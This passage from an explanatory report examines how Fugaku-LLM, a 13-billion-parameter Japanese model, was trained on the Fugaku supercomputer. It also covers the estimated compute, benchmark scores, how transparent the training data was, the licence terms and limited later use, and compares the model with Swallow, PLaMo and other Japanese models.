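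*Scaling Neural-Network-Based Molecular Dynamics with Long-Range Electrostatic Interactions* (2025) explains that Fugaku's network, Tofu interconnect D, connects each node directly to ten others in a six-dimensional grid. Messages to more distant nodes pass through the ones in between, where they compete with other traffic. Nakamura, Saji and colleagues therefore developed a two-way ring in which nodes exchange data only with direct neighbours (*富岳上の大規模機械学習におけるAll-reduce通信の高速化*, 2024). They used it to replace some of the all-reduce operations in the LLM training code and measured the speed. The six researchers included Yokota, two members of RIKEN and two from Metro, Inc., a company outside the seven-member partnership.

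The partners' claim of threefold faster communication rests on this work, which the team presented at a meeting on high-performance computing in March 2024. Tokyo Tech's Japanese release cites the paper as the point of comparison but does not specify which routine was three times slower, though it was presumably Fugaku's standard all-reduce. The paper is a technical report and was not peer reviewed. The new ring replaced only some of the operations, so communication as a whole may have sped up by less than threefold. The sixfold and threefold figures cannot be multiplied together because they concern different parts of the training time.

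### How long the training should have taken

The partners gave no training time in their releases or on the model card, but their other figures allow an estimate. Tokyo Tech's English release gives the size of the training text as 380 billion tokens, and the Japanese release rounds this to about 400 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 13-billion-parameter model on 380 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² operations. The 13,824 nodes used, 8.7% of Fugaku, have a combined 32-bit peak of 9.3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

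| Share of 32-bit peak | Estimated time | Estimated node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (theoretical) | 3.7 days | 1.2 million |
| 50% (the target) | 7 days | 2.4 million |
| 25% (September 2023) | 15 days | 4.9 million |
| 10% (May 2023) | 37 days | 12.2 million |

The estimates cover one uninterrupted run, excluding test runs, restarts after failures and fine-tuning. The partners have not reported whether the final run exceeded 25%. Even so, the software work clearly mattered. At the May 2023 speed, the final run alone would have used more than the 10 million node-hours that Matsuoka had thought would be enough for a model like GPT-3.5. At 25%, it would have needed about half of that.

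By the same arithmetic, an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, does as much work as about 92 Fugaku nodes if the nodes run at 25% of their 16-bit peak and the A100 runs at half of its own, the rate the project's members assumed for OpenAI. The 13,824 nodes would then equal about 150 A100s. In their slides for MEXT, the members listed 60 days' use of 480 A100s at ABCI among the computing resources of the study group that became LLM-jp. That fairly modest cluster could have done Fugaku-LLM's main training run in about five days, faster than Fugaku.

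The run was also much smaller than the one Kobayashi had described to Fujitsu. It used less than half as many nodes and a tenth of GPT-3's computation. He had planned to start with a model about a tenth the size of the final one and improve it through repeated experiments. If GPT-3 was the intended final scale, the released model is closer in scale to his planned starting model.

The Next Platform suggested that all of Fugaku could train a model with perhaps 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. This estimate scales both the model and the training text by 11.5, the same factor as the increase in nodes. Computation grows with the product of the two, so it would increase more than 130-fold, and the run would take over 11 times as long. At 25% of peak performance, it would occupy Japan's main research supercomputer for about five and a half months.

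### Lessons for Fugaku's successor

When they released Fugaku-LLM, the partners wrote that their findings could help in designing Fugaku's successor. The earlier slides for MEXT had been more specific about what that machine needed. The members saw 16-bit arithmetic as the A64FX's greatest weakness and thought it directly reduced the chip's deep learning speed. They expected chip makers to compete on fast, low-precision matrix multiplication, and considered high memory bandwidth, a strength of the A64FX relative to its arithmetic, essential but no longer enough.

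The plans for FugakuNEXT fit this diagnosis. In August 2025 RIKEN announced that Fujitsu would design the machine's CPUs and Nvidia its GPUs. It is much harder to show that the language-model project influenced the decision to use GPUs. The members' slides listed four leading American and European supercomputers, Aurora, Frontier, El Capitan and LUMI, each with more than 20,000 GPUs, so RIKEN had ample reason to add them even without Fugaku-LLM.

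RIKEN has also stopped relying on Fugaku alone for AI. In an overview updated in April 2026, RIKEN R-CCS, which runs the machine, advises researchers to pair it with a GPU supercomputer when they need GPUs or the latest deep-learning software. It recommends Fugaku mainly for running trained models on CPUs and for neural networks that approximate physical simulations. The overview's list of AI software includes PyTorch and a tool for data-parallel training, but not DeepSpeedFugaku.

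The project's matrix library suits the A64FX's cores and memory, and its two-way ring follows the layout of the Tofu network, so neither would carry over unchanged to a machine with different processors and connections. Experience in balancing copies, slices and pipeline groups is easier to reuse because large GPU systems pose the same problem. Yokota had already applied it to Fugaku-LLM on CPUs and Swallow on GPUs.

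## The aim of a home-built Japanese model and how far it was met

The project's official purpose in 2023 was to develop a training method, but when the partners released Fugaku-LLM in May 2024, they also presented it as a Japanese alternative to foreign models. They expected a domestic model to write better Japanese, and they wanted to know everything that went into its training. They also cited a worldwide shortage of GPUs and economic security, meaning a country's ability to keep vital technology running without relying on others.

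### The case for a domestic model

The oldest argument for a home-built model was about language. When the project began, The Japan News' *Supercomputer Fugaku to train AI in Japanese language model* (2023) explained that systems such as ChatGPT learned mainly from English text online, so their Japanese sounded unnatural or inaccurate. The team planned to correct this by training on a large amount of Japanese text. A year later, according to The Decoder's *Fugaku-LLM is an open source language model optimized for Japanese*, the researchers still complained that existing models confused rare characters and misapplied Japanese conventions of communication. But by then OpenAI had released a version of GPT-4 optimised for Japanese, and projects with the Japanese government were already using it. Foreign companies could evidently fix some of these weaknesses when they wanted Japanese customers.

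According to Tokyo Tech's Japanese release, demand for language models had made it hard to buy the latest GPUs in large numbers. But a model of Fugaku-LLM's size could have been trained on about 150 Nvidia A100s, and LLM-jp had already trained a model of that size on GPUs. The shortage was therefore a better reason to learn to use Fugaku than to train this particular model on it.

The partners based their claim about economic security on the processor. In the English release, Tokyo Tech described Fugaku's chips as Japanese CPUs manufactured by Fujitsu. Fujitsu designed the chip, the A64FX, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it, and its instruction set comes from Arm, a British company. Japan could not have produced more of these chips without Taiwan. But Fugaku was already installed in Kobe, and no foreign supplier could take its processors back. This gave Japan some security for as long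 as the machine lasted, though not for its replacement, which will use Nvidia GPUs.

Many governments were making similar arguments. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei et al., 2025), a survey of national AI projects intended to draw lessons for Ukraine, found that reducing reliance on foreign technology was a common priority. The countries surveyed either trained models from scratch or adapted existing ones, such as Meta's Llama. The Fugaku team trained its model from scratch, while most Japanese companies had adapted existing ones.

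### Training from scratch with 13 billion parameters

Training from scratch means starting with random parameters, so everything the model learns comes from text its developers chose. About 60% of Fugaku-LLM's 380 billion training tokens, or roughly 230 billion, were Japanese, and the rest were English, mathematics and computer code.

The partners chose 13 billion parameters as a compromise. Larger models generally perform better, and most of the models that Japanese companies built in 2023 had 7 billion parameters. But larger models need more hardware to run. At 16 bits per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 GB and fits on one 80 GB GPU, while a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB and needs at least two.

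Tokyo Tech inferred in the English release that the model was probably more powerful than other domestic models because of its size. This inference was weak because LLM-jp and the companies Preferred Networks and Stockmark had each released, in September or October 2023, a model of the same size (13 billion parameters) that was trained from scratch. The amount of training text also matters, and Preferred Networks had trained PLaMo-13B on 1.5 trillion tokens, according to the catalogue of Japanese models on ecosyste.ms. That was about four times as much text as Fugaku-LLM was trained on.

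Continual pre-training takes a finished model, usually a foreign one, and trains it further on Japanese text. Swallow, a family of models that Yokota also worked on, was built this way. Its developers started with Llama 2, which was strong in English, added Japanese characters and word fragments to its vocabulary, and trained it on a new collection of Japanese text. This kept most of what Llama 2 had learned and took a fraction of the computation needed to train a comparable model from scratch.

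*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024) lists the training budgets of 35 models, which show the difference in scale. The table uses its figures for 13-billion-parameter models, except in the Fugaku-LLM row, which follows the partners' releases. Saito and colleagues had assumed that half of Fugaku-LLM's training text was Japanese.

| Model | Starting point | Total training text (billion tokens) | Japanese text (billion tokens) |
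|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM 13B | From scratch | 380 | about 230 |
| LLM-jp-13B v2.0 | From scratch | 260 | 130 |
| Sarashina2-13B | From scratch | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Swallow 13B | Llama 2 13B | 2,100, of which Meta supplied 2,000 | 102 |

Swallow's developers added only about 100 billion tokens of training, which takes about a quarter as much computation as Fugaku-LLM's main run. In total, the resulting model had been trained on more than five times as much text as Fugaku-LLM, most of it English.

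The partners' main objection to this approach was that developers build on a model without knowing what text it was trained on. Meta did not publish Llama 2's training text, so Swallow's developers could not check it for errors, bias or private information. The Fugaku team knew every stage of its model's training, which the partners argued made the model more transparent and safer.

Independence from foreign companies is a less clear-cut advantage. A foreign developer cannot easily take back an open model that a Japanese laboratory has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones, and Matsuoka had warned the Finance Ministry about losing access in this way. If that happened, a country that had only adapted other people's models would have to learn to build its own. Training from scratch gave the Fugaku team the necessary practice, even if the resulting model was weaker.

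### Scores on the Japanese MT-Bench

The partners' evidence for the model's quality came from the Japanese MT-Bench, a test provided by Stability AI. The test has eight categories of ten questions, and each question has a follow-up. Another language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, grades the answers out of 10. The partners ran the test themselves on the version of Fugaku-LLM that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The model card from Tokyo Tech and its partners lists all the scores.

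| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Humanities | 9.18 |
| Roleplay | 8.20 |
| STEM (science and technology) | 7.25 |
| Writing | 7.25 |
| Extraction (finding facts in a text) | 4.10 |
| Reasoning | 3.40 |
| Mathematics | 2.30 |
| Coding | 2.10 |
| **Average** | **5.47** |

The press releases round the average score to 5.5, but the top four categories average almost 8 and the bottom four almost 3. The model could write fluently about history or science, but it usually failed when a question required an exact answer. The low score for extraction is probably the most serious for business use, since finding a name or a figure in a document is a routine office task.

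The press releases gave only the average score and the humanities score, which was 9.18. Based on the humanities score, the partners expected the model to hold natural conversations using *keigo*, the Japanese system of honorific speech. The humanities questions do not specifically test honorifics, so the score did not show that the model could do this. The Decoder reported the humanities score without the average, which made the model look much stronger than it was.

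The partners called Fugaku-LLM the best model only among open models produced in Japan and trained on their developers' own data. This excluded foreign models, closed Japanese models, and any made by continual pre-training. Depending on what the partners meant by "own data", it may also have excluded PLaMo-13B, whose developers used public collections of text. The partners did not name the models they had compared or give their scores.

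The excluded models included the strongest competitors. *swallow llama* reported that the Swallow models had the highest score among open models on a Japanese benchmark in December 2023. *RakutenAI-7B* (Rakuten Group, 2024) then claimed first place among open 7-billion-parameter models for Rakuten's adaptation of Mistral 7B, a French model. These results also came from the developers' own tests, and the benchmarks differed, so the three claims do not contradict each other.

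Scores from different versions of the MT-Bench are hard to compare. Swallow Project's *About evaluation* explains that the project's scores are lower than those in other rankings, probably because it used a later version of GPT-4 as the grader, although the order of the models hardly changed. The project cannot confirm Fugaku-LLM's score of 5.47, because it gave the MT-Bench only to fine-tuned models and tested only the base model of Fugaku-LLM.

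### How it compared with adapted foreign models

The best outside evidence comes from Saito and colleagues, who evaluated 35 base models on 19 tests in Japanese and English. It is not entirely independent, because Yokota and several developers of Swallow were among the paper's authors.

They found that the five Japanese models trained from scratch, including Fugaku-LLM, consistently scored below the continually pre-trained ones. They suggested that this was because the from-scratch models were fairly small and had less training, and gave Fugaku-LLM as an example. The comparison somewhat favours the continually pre-trained models, since four of the 15 had 70 billion parameters and no from-scratch model had more than 13 billion. For their size, the from-scratch models did reasonably well on most of the Japanese tests except arithmetic and programming, where Fugaku-LLM's MT-Bench scores were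 also weak.

Saito and colleagues also found that training on Japanese text helped models answer questions about Japan and translate from English into Japanese, but made little difference to their performance in arithmetic, programming or academic subjects. Models that did well in these subjects in English nearly always did well in them in Japanese, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. The researchers combined the scores into a few underlying abilities and compared these with the computation used to train each model on each language. The general ability rose with the computation used for English (a correlation of 0.92), and the specifically Japanese ability with the computation used for Japanese (0.78).

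By this pattern, Fugaku-LLM should have had an advantage over Swallow 13B in knowledge of Japan, because it was trained on more than twice as much Japanese text. The paper does not confirm this. Its examples of models with high Japanese ability are the Swallow and Sarashina2 families. In a further analysis, Fugaku-LLM was among several Japanese models with low scores on a factor linked to common-sense questions and reading comprehension in Japanese. That factor depended much more on English training than on Japanese training.

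The two approaches differed most in the amount of English training data. Fugaku-LLM was trained on at most about 150 billion tokens of English, mathematics and code combined, while Llama 2 was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens of English. If general ability depends mainly on the quantity of English, as the correlations suggest, the Fugaku team could not have matched Swallow with the text and computation it used, however good its Japanese data.

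More computation could change this. Abe, Chubachi and colleagues (2024) trained PLaMo-100B, a Japanese model with 100 billion parameters, from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, and reported results competitive with GPT-4, particularly on Japanese-specific tasks. Training it took about 40 times as much computation as Fugaku-LLM's main run.

### What outsiders can inspect

In the May 2023 press release, Inui of Tohoku University promised an open-source model with traceable training data. The Japan News reported that the team would develop ways to deal with copyright infringement and leaks of personal data. Yokota told the newspaper that the developers would ensure transparency as they worked.

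The partners published the model, the training software and their own test results, but not the main training text. CyberAgent had collected the Japanese part, which the English release describes as proprietary. The releases give the shares of Japanese and other kinds of text but do not list websites, books or dates, and the model card has an entry only for the fine-tuning data. An outside researcher who finds a false statement in Fugaku-LLM's answers therefore cannot trace it to its source text.

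The fine-tuning data are easier to examine. The ecosyste.ms catalogue lists two public collections: OASST1, which contains conversations written by volunteers, and Dolly, which contains instructions and answers written by employees of the American company Databricks. These collections show how the model learned to answer questions but give very little information about where it got its knowledge. PLaMo-13B's developers were more open about the main training run and named the public collections they had used, including Japanese Wikipedia.

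The transparency that the partners claimed in 2024 was therefore mostly for themselves. For Japanese developers it was still an improvement on Llama 2, because people in Japan knew what the model had been trained on, but it fell well short of what Inui had described. The quota's rules made results public by default, though evidently they did not cover text that a partner had collected. The partners did not explain why they withheld this text, but CyberAgent sells its own AI services and may well have regarded it as a commercial asset.

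The licence also falls short of the promise of an open-source model. Anyone may use, change and redistribute Fugaku-LLM, including commercially, and the developers claim no rights to its output. But users must pass the same terms on to others and state any changes they have made. They may not use the model for medical purposes, including health advice, or to provide legal or financial advice without a qualified professional. They must also compensate the developers for any loss their use causes. The usual definition of open source does not allow a licence to exclude whole fields of work, so "open model" is more accurate. The Decoder wrongly reported that the model came under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without such exclusions.

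To download the model from Hugging Face, users must also accept the terms and share their contact details.

### Fugaku-LLM among other Japanese models

The model card lists version 2.2 of LLM-jp's tokenizer, with vocabularies for Japanese, English and code. LLM-jp had started from the Fugaku project's tokenizer, so the Fugaku team used another group's improved version of its own work. This makes Fujitsu's role less certain, because the Fujitsu tokenizer technology Kobayashi had mentioned may have belonged to an earlier version.

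LLM-jp has since gone further in the direction Inui described. Its stated aim in the paper *LLM-jp* was to develop fully open Japanese models. On 28 September 2026 it released LLM-jp-4.1, three models with 8.6 billion to 33.2 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to NII's announcement, *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), the group also published the data it used to train the models after pre-training. The new series is better at mathematics and science than the previous one and can call other programs, which makes it suitable for building AI agents. LLM-jp is now working on version 4.2.

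Japanese companies are still making the case for a domestic model. The Tokyo company Sakana AI has until now adapted open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it planned to start training its own, Sawara, in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*, reports that a small version is due in early 2027 and a larger one later. David Ha, the company's chief executive, said foreign open models tended to be biased towards their creators and might refuse questions about Japanese politics. He also said government agencies often wanted to audit the training data and run a model on their own premises.

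These reasons are close to the Fugaku partners', with more emphasis on defence and less on the quality of the model's Japanese. Ha acknowledged that one domestic model would not end Japan's reliance on foreign AI. Sakana has not disclosed Sawara's size or any test results, so it is too early to compare the model with Fugaku-LLM.

### Use since the release

The partners hoped that other researchers would improve Fugaku-LLM and use it for new work, such as automating parts of scientific research or simulating societies of thousands of AIs. There is little evidence that many did. In December 2024, seven months after the release, Hugging Face showed 67 downloads of the base model in the previous month and considered it too little used for the site's hosted service. That figure excludes the fine-tuned version, which most people would have preferred for conversation, and use through Fujitsu's portal,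 but it is still far below the millions of downloads of Swallow's models.

The model index on Hugging Face listed only the 13-billion-parameter model and its fine-tuned version, and the partners do not appear to have announced a successor. Nobody can currently train a new version on Fugaku, because RIKEN shut the machine down on 14 November 2026 after an intrusion and had set no restart date when it reported to MEXT on 3 December.
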